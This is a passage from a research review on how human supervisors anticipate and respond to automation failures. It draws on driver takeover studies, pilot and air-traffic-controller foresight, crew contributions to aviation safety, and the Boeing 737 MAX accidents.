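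But three drivers with the early request took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two pressed the buttons wrongly at the first attempt, and the third had both feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. With the late request, all three would probably have reacted too late. Under United Nations rules, the car itself starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk if the driver does not respond, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request, which would be too late for an obstacle nine seconds away.

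### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Earlier experiments on the same track used almost the same scenario, but the car didn't ask the driver to take over. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, report that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, a balloon car or a garbage bag. The drivers had spent 30 minutes supervising a highly reliable system that steered and controlled the speed. They had been told about its limitations and were reminded if they looked away too much. When the car in front swerved, their own car neither braked nor warned them.

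Keeping their hands on the wheel did not help drivers avoid a crash. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) found that 9 of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not. The drivers who crashed steered late or not at all, and none of them braked. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. The researchers asked about trust only afterwards, so the crash may have influenced some answers. But nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

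Unlike the Ford's driver in San Antonio, these drivers were looking at the road. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the obstacle but made the wrong projection, because they expected the car to steer round it. A supervisor has to predict the machine as well as the traffic. A takeover request makes this easier because it signals that the car is about to stop driving. In the later experiment, all but one of the 33 drivers who received a request said they understood that they needed to act.

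The 15 drivers with cruise control also understood this, without a request from the car. If they had been as likely to crash as the drivers in Victor's experiments, the chance of all 15 avoiding a crash would have been less than 1%. They had been steering all along, so they had no reason to think the car would do it for them. This compares separate experiments, but it suggests that a driver's everyday role can make her responsibility clear without an alert.

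### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, only five of which took place in a real car. They argue that simulators may still show correctly what makes drivers faster or slower, even if the times are wrong. Simulator times could be too slow, because a driver who cannot get hurt may be in less of a hurry, or too fast, because she knows that something is likely to happen soon. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, warns that real reactions may be slower because real drives are longer and interventions rarer. Some of its participants could guess roughly when the request would come.

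Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads, reported by four manufacturers. That is less than half of Zhang's 2.72 seconds, but the drivers, cars and situations were all different, so the gap cannot be attributed to the simulators. The test-track results have a similar problem. In Gold's simulator, drivers coming out of automation steered 0.86 to 1.47 seconds later than drivers who had been in control throughout. On the track, the delay with the late request was only about 0.28 seconds compared with cruise control. The track was more realistic, but its drivers also had time to get ready before the hazard appeared.

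Wang and Zhou's data are the most natural, since their drivers were making ordinary journeys and many took over without being asked. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the typical lead was 0.08 seconds and braking is itself a common way to switch such a system off. The recordings also start from disengagements, so we cannot tell from them how often a driver should have taken over and did not.

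### Acting without a request

Takeover experiments mostly measure how people respond to a request to take over. Of the 520 conditions in Zhang's analysis, 486 included one. Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments in which the hazard and the request came at different moments, because they could not tell which one the driver was responding to. In one of these, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so they could take over without being asked. Excluding such experiments makes sense for measuring reaction time, but they are the ones in which foresight would show. A driver who would have slowed down without a request can have the same takeover time as one who would have kept reading until the crash.

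Victor's experiments come closer to testing this, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle on their own. But the obstacle was in plain view, so we can't tell how many would have acted on a fainter or earlier cue. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers dealt with hazards proactively when driving manually. With the automation on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision.

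## How drivers anticipate, with and without automation

To measure anticipation, researchers need a situation where drivers can see signs of trouble well before it is certain, and a record of what they do in the meantime. Researchers first studied anticipation in ordinary driving, where no alarm or takeover request signals when to act.

### Reading the road in manual driving

Researchers usually measure drivers' anticipation with the hazard perception test, in which a person watches filmed road scenes and responds when she detects a potential hazard. According to Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving in light of defensive behavior*, scores on these tests help predict collisions and distinguish novices from experienced drivers. They add that hazard perception is the only driving skill that research has consistently linked to crashes.

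But the viewer has nothing to steer, so the tests measure what she notices and understands, not what she would do. Kerautret and colleagues put 36 people in a simulator to study the response as well. In some trials, a message on a phone mounted on the windscreen warned of a hazard, and an oncoming car then appeared in the driver's lane. Drivers slowed after the message, before the car was in sight, and their heart rates peaked lower than when the car came without warning. They were willing to act early, but they had learned of the hazard from the message rather than noticing it themselves.

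In his doctoral research, Stahl (2015) studied whether drivers find the cues themselves. He treated anticipation as a skill that depends on consciously perceiving visual cues and working out what they imply. He measured it by "pre-event actions", such as slowing down before a conflict is unmistakable. For example, if a car merges in front of the vehicle ahead, that vehicle will probably have to brake, and a driver who sees this can slow down before its brake lights come on. In simulator experiments by Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson, experienced drivers acted early more often than novices. A display that highlighted the cues also helped novices act early, but it appeared only when the cues did, so they may have been reacting to the display rather than the traffic.

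*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, adapts four situations from this earlier work. In each, the early cues are ambiguous. For instance, a car stuck behind a slow truck may pull out, or it may brake and wait. The last column of the table gives the average time between the first visible cue and the event that resolved the ambiguity.

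| Situation | Early cues | Event | Time between (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow tractor ahead of a line of cars | The tractor; cars closing up and braking in turn | The car directly ahead brakes | 36.6 |
| A slow truck in the next lane with a car behind it | The gap between them shrinks | The car signals to pull out | 10.4 |
| A car overtaking towards an oncoming truck | The car pulls out; the truck comes into view | The car signals to cut back in | 9.6 |
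| A stranded truck and police cars in the next lane | The stopped vehicles; other cars merging and braking | The car directly ahead brakes | 13.0 |

Ten seconds is much longer than the 2.72 seconds drivers take on average to respond to a takeover request. Drivers can't use all of it, because a tractor on a distant bend may mean little until the cars behind it start to bunch up. But a driver who noticed the cues halfway through could still respond well before one who waited for the brake lights.

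### Slower to brake when the car is driving

Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, compared the same people with and without automation. The 39 participants drove about 18 km of simulated road manually and a similar stretch with the car controlling its own steering and speed. Half drove manually first. Three times in each stretch, the car ahead braked hard because another car pulled out of a side road, an oncoming car turned across its path or a traffic light turned red. Drivers could see the cause three seconds before the brake lights came on.

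When driving manually, drivers braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the brake lights came on. That is too quick for most people to notice a light and move a foot to the pedal, so many of them must have been responding to the earlier cue. With the automation on, they braked after 1.89 seconds, a difference of about 27 metres at 40 miles an hour. Their smallest gap to the car ahead, measured as the time it would take to cover it, fell from 2.54 seconds to 1.60.

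Part of the delay may have been physical, because Merat and Jamson had asked drivers to take their feet off the pedals during automated driving. The kind of event also mattered, with drivers anticipating the traffic light best and the car from the side road worst. *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), likewise found that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than a secondary task did.

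The automated car also had an alarm, which sounded when the car needed to brake harder than its system could manage. Merat and Jamson's companion paper, *How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, reports that 37 of the 39 drivers braked only after the alarm when a car pulled out of the side road. Even at the traffic light, 20 braked only after the alarm. Merat and Jamson could not tell whether these drivers had stopped following the traffic until the alarm brought their attention back to it, or had seen the problem and deliberately waited. The answer matters for design because drivers who have lost track of the traffic need help seeing it, while those who are deliberately waiting need a reason to act sooner.

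### What an alarm does to foresight

He and colleagues kept the automation the same and varied what the driver saw. Their 48 participants used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a simulator. Half were novices, who had held a licence for less than three years and had driven under 10,000 km in the past year. The experienced half had been fully licensed for at least eight years and had driven more than 20,000 km. Everyone could play a word game on a touchscreen beside the wheel, and a small bonus encouraged them to play while still putting safety first.

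Each driver met the four situations twice, in eight scenarios altogether. In one version the automation could cope. In the other, the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision, because the cruise control could brake at no more than 0.3 g. Sixteen drivers used each of three displays:

- The basic display showed only whether the automation was on.
- The alarm display also projected bars onto the road ahead, which showed how hard the next car could brake before the cruise control would fail to cope. If the system reached that limit, the bars turned red and the car beeped for the driver to take over. This request came as the event itself began, so it gave no advance notice.
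- The traffic display had all of this plus a small diagram of the surrounding vehicles, their possible paths and the places where they might conflict.

Three raters watched video of each driver's hands and feet. They counted a driver as anticipating if she acted before the event, such as by braking or lowering the set speed, or prepared to act, such as by holding a foot over the pedal. If she had not looked at any of the cues, He and colleagues discounted these movements.

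| Result | Basic display | Alarm display | Traffic display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating, relative to the basic display | 1 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Attention to the cues | Similar to the traffic display | Later and less | Similar to the basic display |
| Smallest gap when the driver had to act | Shortest | In between | Longest |
| Smallest gap when the automation could cope | Longer | Shortest | Longer |
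| Trust, on a seven-point scale, relative to the basic display | 0 | +1.59 | +0.94 |

If drivers with the basic display anticipated 20% of the events (an illustrative figure), these odds would mean about 39% with the traffic display and 6% with the alarm display. The confidence intervals are wide, but each difference is statistically significant.

With the alarm display, no driver acted before the event in any of the 128 scenarios. A few prepared and then waited for the request. Others looked at the cues late or spent more time on the game. So both explanations that Merat and Jamson left open are probably partly true. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the bars, because no driver had one without the other.

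The alarm display still made drivers safer than the basic display when they had to act. An alarm can suppress foresight and yet improve safety. Suppose a driver who looks ahead misses 20% of hazards, an alarm misses 5%, and their misses are independent. If she keeps looking ahead with the alarm on, only 1% of hazards get past both. If she relies on the alarm alone, 5% do, five times as many but far fewer than the 20% she would miss without it. If the alarm missed 30%, though, relying on it alone would leave her worse off than having no alarm. In practice, both often miss the same hazards, such as an unlit car at night, so more than 1% would usually get past the combination.

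A very good alarm makes looking ahead seem pointless to drivers, because looking ahead helps them only on the rare occasions when the alarm fails or comes too late. The requests in this experiment never failed, so no driver had a chance to learn that looking ahead could help. Drivers were also more satisfied with the automation when it had the alarm display than when it had either of the others, which suggests that a manufacturer guided by customer ratings would choose the display that most discouraged looking ahead.

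The traffic display increased anticipation mainly by getting drivers to prepare, but they did not act early significantly more often than with the basic display. The diagram showed only the vehicles that mattered and marked the likely conflict, so the software had done part of the anticipating. A real car would need data from other vehicles and from the road to draw the diagram, and with those data it could slow down by itself.

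Experience clearly helps in manual driving, but it made no significant difference to anticipation in this study. With 24 drivers in each group, the study may have been too small to detect one. Experienced drivers benefited more from the traffic display, keeping larger gaps than novices even though they took more long glances at the game.

### Examiners who did not wait to be asked

Experts might be less likely than ordinary drivers to wait for the alarm. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) tested eight examiner trainers from the Dutch driving-test organisation. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel, with a live view of the road on a screen. The car appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, but a hidden driver was in control. The system simulated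 Level 3 automation, so participants were free to look away. The researchers asked them to think aloud throughout.

The system asked participants to take over 84 times. They also took over 43 times without a request, in a little under ten hours of testing. The number of unrequested takeovers depends partly on how the experimenters ran the sessions, since many happened with two experimenters who more often let a situation escalate, for example by allowing a large gap to open ahead. Participants also had to take over for motorway exits, which the system could not follow.

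The assessors mostly explained their early takeovers in terms of other road users. One took over because "otherwise you don't flow well with the other traffic". Another worried that drivers behind would not understand why the car was going so slowly. A third said that if he were examining a candidate, he would hope to see them anticipate the need to change lanes and take over themselves. The car was not about to hit anything in these cases. The assessors were drawing on what they knew about other drivers' expectations, which is closer to contextual judgement than to spotting a hazard.

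The drivers also kept watching for trouble. One checked the mirrors so that "if [the system] doesn't do it, I do it". When the system asked them to take over and they could see no reason for it, they looked for one, and one driver wondered whether he had missed something. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the drivers treated a Level 3 system much like a Level 2 one.

This is better evidence of what skilled supervision looks like than of how common it is. One participant attributed his alertness to his profession, and another admitted that using the system tempted him not to look around. Talking about their driving for over an hour probably also kept participants attentive. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, picked out the themes and quotations from the transcripts. Other models found similar themes, but no human researcher separately analyzed the transcripts for comparison.

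### Takeovers on ordinary journeys

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from everyday driving, without a researcher in the car, by 364 drivers in 99 car models. That is about six takeovers per recorded drive, but the dataset consists of short clips around each takeover, so it does not give an hourly rate. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who run openpilot, software that can either drive the car or log what the factory system does. These volunteers are probably keener on driving automation than most drivers.

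About 60% of the takeovers came with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. A driver who takes over because her exit is coming up is thinking ahead about her route, but she has not detected a problem. In another 38%, the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. These are the cases in which the driver might have foreseen a problem.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, such as very hard braking or drifting out of the lane. In 43% of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. In nearly a third of the rapid-closing cases, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in it late or did not match it. The driver may well have seen something in these cases that the car had not, although the recordings cannot show which component was at fault.

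Most of these interventions were late. In the rapid-closing cases, the lowest time to collision after takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds and was below two seconds in 40% of cases. A good measure of anticipation would show how far the danger had developed by the time the driver intervened.

Wang and Zhou come close to this with a measure called looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, looming is 0.25 per second when the gap is 40 metres, and it rises as the gap shrinks. They fitted a model of human braking to drivers' behaviour after 822 takeovers, then used it to predict how a person would have driven during each second of the approach, while the automation was still in control. If the real car had more looming than the model predicted, it had braked less or later than a person would have.

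Drivers were more likely to take over when this happened. Each additional 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after allowing for speed, closing speed and looming itself. But adding this measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, and other models of recent movement could capture much of the same information.

The result fits the idea that drivers compare the car's driving with what they would do and step in when it lags behind. This is a kind of foresight, because they act before a collision and usually without an alarm. But they look ahead by only a second or so, whereas the cues in the Toronto simulator were visible ten seconds or more in advance. Wang and Zhou start each episode when the gap begins to close, so they would miss a driver who had already taken over because of something further down the road.

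### Would the car have coped?

A driver who brakes because the car is approaching a lorry too fast may have prevented a crash, or she may have felt uncomfortable and braked a second before the automation would have. The recording looks the same in both cases. Wang and Zhou say their data do not show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

The researchers also collected 1,268 episodes in which the car closed on another vehicle and the driver did not take over. Comparing the outcomes of these episodes with those of the takeovers would be misleading, because drivers presumably leave the automation on when the approach looks mild.

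A fairer test would start from the same moment and let the automation keep driving. Researchers could try simulating this for the clips in which openpilot was driving, since its code is public, but they would have to assume what the other vehicle would do. Another approach is to put drivers in situations that the experimenter already knows the car can or cannot handle.

He and colleagues did the latter and found that drivers anticipated about as often when the automation could handle the event as when it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study was fairly small. Drivers could tell that a conflict was coming, but apparently not whether they would have to intervene. The one hint of finer judgement was that experienced drivers took fewer long glances at the game when the automation could not handle the event.

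Suppose a car handles 95 of every 100 conflicts, and its driver steps in early on 40% of all conflicts, whether or not the car needs help. She would prevent two of the five failures and intervene needlessly 38 times. That could still be worthwhile, since braking a little early does so little harm. But counting all 40 interventions as successful supervision would overstate her contribution twentyfold.

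### A request to watch before a request to act

The findings on alarms suggest a different design, in which the car prompts the driver to look before it requests any action. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 41 people in a simulator in Munich. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself through towns at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, a voice said "Please monitor", while the automation stayed on. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds before a collision. If nobody did, the driver could return to the game after the crossing. On another drive, the same people got only the takeover request, with the same five seconds to respond.

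This arrangement divides the work of anticipation sensibly. Using only a map, the car can warn the driver of an upcoming crossing long before its sensors could detect anyone there. The driver then looks for pedestrians.

The table shows the results for the 38 people whose data Lu and colleagues could use, including eye-tracking data from 34 of them. Times are measured from the takeover request, so the negative figure means that drivers on average already had a hand on the wheel when the request came.

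| Measure | With a monitoring request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road at the takeover request | 61 of 68 events | 15 of 67 events |
| Hand on the wheel | −0.38 s | 2.64 s |
| Start of braking | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

With the monitoring request, drivers put their hands on the wheel three seconds sooner but began braking only 0.44 seconds sooner. Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for an extra 0.44 seconds would slow the car by another 13 km/h, which could matter a good deal to a pedestrian. Drivers rarely intervened by mistake, braking at only one of the 114 crossings where nobody was waiting. They reported a lower workload with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred it.

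On a final drive, Lu and colleagues left out the takeover request. The voice told drivers to monitor the road and pedestrians stepped out, but no further warning came, as could happen if the car's sensors failed to detect them. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the request, although the researchers had told every driver that it would come only if the car detected the danger. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had after their second takeover request, although practice should have made them quicker. Like the drivers on the Swedish test track who watched themselves hit a balloon car, the three who hit the pedestrians had the cue and enough time to respond, but expected the car to act or to tell them when to.

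Drivers would also need more patience on real roads. In the experiment, pedestrians crossed at two of every five crossings on the main drives. If they crossed at one in fifty, a driver would get 50 monitoring requests, and spend ten minutes watching in twelve-second stretches, for each time she had to act. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers began to ignore notifications that rarely required a response. But if a takeover request reliably follows whenever there is danger, drivers may learn to wait for it. Lu and colleagues suggest varying how often a takeover request follows a monitoring request, to see whether that changes how much drivers trust and rely on it.

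## Thinking ahead in cockpits and air traffic control

In the simulator studies, drivers had ten seconds or more between the first cue and the event. Pilots often have minutes or hours, and they treat using that time as a basic skill. Rogers (1998), in *Thinking Ahead*, describes good pilots as "ahead of the airplane" most of the time, anticipating where the aircraft is going, what will happen next and what they will have to do about it.

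Even routine flying requires some prediction. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, explain that large aircraft respond to the controls after a delay and that most control inputs have side effects. For example, raising the nose to climb also slows the aircraft, and banking to turn can lose height. A pilot who corrects only the error she sees now will keep correcting too late.

Over longer periods, staying ahead mostly means moving work out of the busy parts of a flight. Pilots have little time to think during taxiing, take-off, approach and landing, but plenty during pre-flight preparation and the cruise. According to Rogers, good pilots rehearse the difficult parts of a flight in advance and keep checking the weather at their destination and at alternative airports. If they then have to divert, they have already worked out much of what is happening and what to do.

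*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) lists similar habits that pilots described to NASA researchers. One is to plan for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) in case the aircraft ahead does not clear the runway. Another is to compare the time an action needs with the time available, which is the lead-time condition.

Rogers warns that a pilot absorbed in thinking ahead may miss something urgent now, and that one who finishes too many tasks early may become bored and complacent later. He calls his model speculative because it rests on anecdotes and preliminary data.

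### Planning at 600 knots

Fighter pilots on low-level missions have little time to think in the air, so they do most of their thinking on the ground. Deblon, Guengant and colleagues studied French pilots to design a computerised assistant for them (*Advances in Navigation Support Systems Based on Operational Pilot's Heuristics*, 1990). They interviewed experts and analysed how pilots worked in a simulator and on a real mission. The mission was to fly a Mirage F1CR over hostile territory at very low altitude, reach a target at an exact time and return.

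An aircraft flying at 600 knots about 60 metres above the ground covers roughly 310 metres every second. Deblon and colleagues note that a pilot who has been supervising automation may need several seconds to resume active control. In three seconds, the aircraft would travel nearly a kilometre.

Before take-off, the pilot chooses his route, sets times for crossing the front lines and tries to imagine everything that might change. He then flies the mission as a sequence of prepared procedures, each with a goal, conditions for starting it and planned responses to possible incidents. When something unexpected happens, he can usually adjust an existing procedure, which is much quicker than working out a new one.

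Deblon and colleagues give an example based on real observations. An unforeseen enemy threatens a pilot early in the mission, so he accelerates. This leaves him less time on the current leg, and he has to postpone some of its checks until the next one. He is also now ahead of schedule and cannot safely slow down, so he lengthens his route. He accelerated in reaction to the threat, but he changed his route to prevent a later problem.

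The study describes how skilled pilots work but does not compare them with pilots who planned less. Deblon and colleagues thought a computer should do the long-range calculations, because people tend to favour the short term and consider only one or two factors. They wanted a pilot on board because he could judge a situation from fragmentary information and invent strategies. The pilot's foresight seems to come largely from preparation, which a machine could also do if somebody could specify the incidents to prepare for.

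### What experienced pilots see coming

Experienced pilots also look further ahead during the flight. Wickens and Dehais review eye-tracking research by Bellenkes and colleagues, in which experienced pilots looked at predictive instruments more than novices did. Experts generally check their instruments more often but more briefly, which suggests that they take in the information faster.

Blaettler, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Representational Momentum in Aviation*, found a more automatic kind of anticipation. They showed novices and expert pilots simulated landings, interrupted each scene with a black screen, then restarted it slightly further forward or back and asked which way it had shifted. In the first experiment, only the experts tended to remember the scene as further forward than it had been when the screen went black, as if the landing had continued in their minds. Although this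 was an error in the test, the same habit would help a pilot keep up with a moving aircraft.

Projection may also affect performance. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Poon found that air force fighter pilots who were better at predicting what would happen next did better in simulated combat. How well the pilots understood the current situation did not significantly predict their performance. The result is a correlation, and Wickens and Dehais admit that the border between understanding and predicting is fuzzy. For example, a pilot who understands that she is on a collision course has already made a prediction.

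Pilots do not always act on what they can foresee. Several studies found that pilots with more flight hours were better at deciding to turn back from worsening weather, mainly because they looked for the cues and knew how to interpret them. But time spent flying in bad weather mattered more than total hours, and pilots who wrongly continued rated their skill and judgement more highly.

The same problem occurs in landings. An approach is unstable if the aircraft has not settled at a suitable speed and rate of descent by a set point before landing. Wickens and Dehais report that crews land after 97% of unstable approaches. Most of these landings end well, so crews learn that continuing was fine. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise rule out this kind of misleading feedback. A go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, so even a very small chance of a crash could justify one.

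Practice makes some flying skills almost automatic, but Wickens and Dehais argue that many decisions can never become automatic. For example, whether to turn back depends on the fuel left, the conditions at other airports and a forecast that may be wrong. Weighing these takes attention, even for an expert pilot, so she can think ahead only when her other tasks leave her attention to spare.

### Controllers who only watch

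Air traffic controllers also depend on prediction. Each aircraft is surrounded by a protected zone shaped like a hockey puck, and the controller must redirect a pilot well before another aircraft enters it. Under a proposal called Free Flight, pilots would take over the job of keeping their aircraft apart, and controllers would mostly monitor them.

In 2001, the psychologists Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested how moving from active control to passive monitoring would affect air traffic controllers' foresight. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an online summary of their experiment, describes how certified controllers handled simulated traffic in both roles. As active controllers, they looked for future conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they spotted a conflict. Metzger and Parasuraman used the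 same traffic patterns in both roles but changed the routes and call signs so that controllers would not recognise them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average warning before a conflict, active control | 251 s |
| Average warning before a conflict, monitoring | 197 s |
| Extra delay from monitoring in heavy traffic (17 aircraft on average) | 118 s |
| Extra delay from monitoring in moderate traffic (11 aircraft on average) | None |
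| Conflicts missed in heavy traffic, both roles | 65% |
| Conflicts missed in moderate traffic, both roles | 15% |

When traffic was heavy, controllers had nearly two minutes less lead time if they were monitoring than if they were in charge. Lighter traffic showed no such difference. One likely reason is that a controller who instructs aircraft knows what they are about to do. Controllers also remembered altitudes better when they were in charge, though the difference was marginal.

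Controllers gave earlier warnings under active control, but they did not miss significantly fewer conflicts. The amount of traffic had a much larger effect. Adding six aircraft raised the share of conflicts missed from about one in seven to nearly two in three. However, the controllers were new to this kind of unstructured airspace and might have improved with practice. They were also monitoring traffic controlled by people, and a machine's behaviour could be easier or harder to predict.

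One remedy is software that flags conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested such an aid with experienced controllers. When it was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, where the aid was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This resembles the effect of alarms on drivers, who looked ahead less when they could wait for a signal. However, one conflict is not enough to show whether the inaccurate aid did more harm than good overall.

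### Counting what crews add

Researchers have implicated human error in 70 to 80% of aircraft accidents, and some people conclude that flying would be safer without pilots. In its 2016 plans for urban air travel, Uber argued for moving to full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues object in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) that accident records leave out the flights that people kept safe.

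Holbrook illustrated how much this could matter with what he called a thought experiment, based on the world's jet traffic from 2007 to 2016, which included 244 million departures and 388 accidents. He assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the accidents and that crews managed a malfunction on 20% of the other flights.

| Attributed to people? | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
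| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 |

In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a NASA team wrote that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed (48.8 million divided by 310). The team called this a "thought exercise". Two months later, Holbrook (2024), in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, attributed the same ratio to an "analysis of flight crew operational performance", which sounds much more like a measurement.

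The 20% comes from a 2013 report by a working group of industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The group's sources included trained observers' records of 9,155 normal flights. The figure covers malfunctions that required the crew to intervene, whether or not the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. For example, a crew might switch to a backup after a minor system fails, on a flight that might have landed safely without the switch.

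The number of accidents prevented depends on the fraction of malfunctions that would have led to one:

accidents prevented = 48.8 million × fraction that would have ended in an accident.

If the fraction is one in 1,000, crews prevented about 48,800 accidents in ten years. If it is one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 to which human error contributed. At one in 157,000, crews prevented as many accidents as human error contributed to. Holbrook's ratio is therefore more useful as a break-even point than as a count of rescues. Crews probably do better than break even, since some malfunctions, such as engine failures, are dangerous if nobody responds.

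We still cannot tell from this whether a crew is safer than the automation that might replace it. Engineers leave many malfunctions to pilots because pilots are there. Without a crew, engineers would have to design the aircraft to handle more of those malfunctions itself. A fair comparison would be between the accidents caused by that automation's failures and those caused by pilots' errors. The 80% figure has the same weakness, because a machine might also have failed in some of the situations where a pilot made a mistake.

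The ratio also doesn't measure foresight. A crew that works through a checklist after a warning light comes on is supervising reactively, however well they do it. Holbrook points out that observers' audits concentrate on how crews respond and do not systematically record anticipation. The count leaves out a pilot who avoids a storm an hour in advance, though she may have prevented more harm than one who deals skilfully with a failed pump.

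Other measures have similar problems. In a survey of airport tower controllers, 92% said that at least once a day they showed resilience, meaning they adapted to keep operations going, but this figure depends on their own judgement of what they did. In a separate analysis of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published heights and routes of their arrival procedures. Some of the other crews may have been sensibly avoiding bad weather, but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the flight tracks do not show why crews deviated.

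The NASA team looked for anticipation more directly in recorded flight data. They took 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to identify states that tended to precede the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had shown these warning signs but were not too fast at 1,000 feet. On one, the pilot changed the selected speed in advance, and on another, the pilot slowed the descent.

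This is closer to evidence of harm prevented, because some flights with those early signs did go too fast. But excess speed at 1,000 feet is far less serious than a crash, some of the algorithm's predictions may have been false alarms, and the pilots may have acted for other reasons.

### The response Boeing took for granted

In the thought experiment, crews get the credit for managing malfunctions. Boeing relied on crews to do this in the 737 MAX without properly testing whether they could, and two of the planes crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew had no good way to predict what it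 would do.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and correct it. The NTSB examined this assumption in a September 2019 report and found that Boeing had simulated the movement alone, without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the same failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alerts while the software kept pushing the nose down.

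The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might produce before assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions. These recommendations address the time pilots need to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. Boeing's test had made that time unrealistically short. A crew's quick response to one clear signal is weak evidence of how fast it will respond to several confusing ones.

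The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim system, which stopped MCAS from moving the nose, and reached their destination. The next crew faced the same fault and crashed, which is unusually strong evidence that the first crew's intervention prevented an accident.

The crew landed safely, but according to Indonesia's accident investigators, their maintenance report left out the shaking control column and the procedure they had used to regain control. The mechanics and the next day's pilots therefore did not know about either. With that information, the airline could have grounded the aircraft before its next flight, and nobody would have had to react quickly in the air.

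### Two pilots and time to spare

Anticipation is easier in aviation than in most work with fast machines. Aircraft follow filed plans and published routes, so crews and controllers can usually tell early when one deviates. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment spotted conflicts three to four minutes ahead on average, enough time to check a suspicion before acting on it. Pilots also have long quiet periods during cruise to prepare for landing, although relying on automation can erode their flying skills.

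Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators, where they can see the results of their decisions without risking lives. But training may prepare them mainly for the events they expect. PsyPost (2018) reported a study in which airline pilots faced a surprise stall. Landman, one of the researchers, warned that skills learned in predictable scenarios may be "brittle" in a real emergency. One pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to change it quickly. Landman added that it was not yet clear how best to train pilots for surprises.

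Two pilots can look ahead more easily than one because, as Rogers notes, one crew member always handles the immediate task of controlling the aircraft, so the other can think about what comes next. They can also check each other's expectations. In briefings, they tell each other what they plan to do and what might go wrong. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, a NASA study, examines these briefings as a form of everyday anticipation and monitoring.

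Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots would remove some of this protection. Under one proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. ALPA opposes any reduction below two pilots on the flight deck, and its president, Jason Ambrosi, called the idea "insane". ALPA is a union with jobs to protect as well as passengers, so its opposition alone is weak evidence.

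In 2025, after a research project on extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies while the other rests, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly concluded that nobody could yet adequately show that such operations in current aircraft would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking, and what would happen if the pilot flying alone became incapacitated. A resting pilot called back to the controls would be in much the same position as a driver answering a takeover request, but might also be groggy from sleep.

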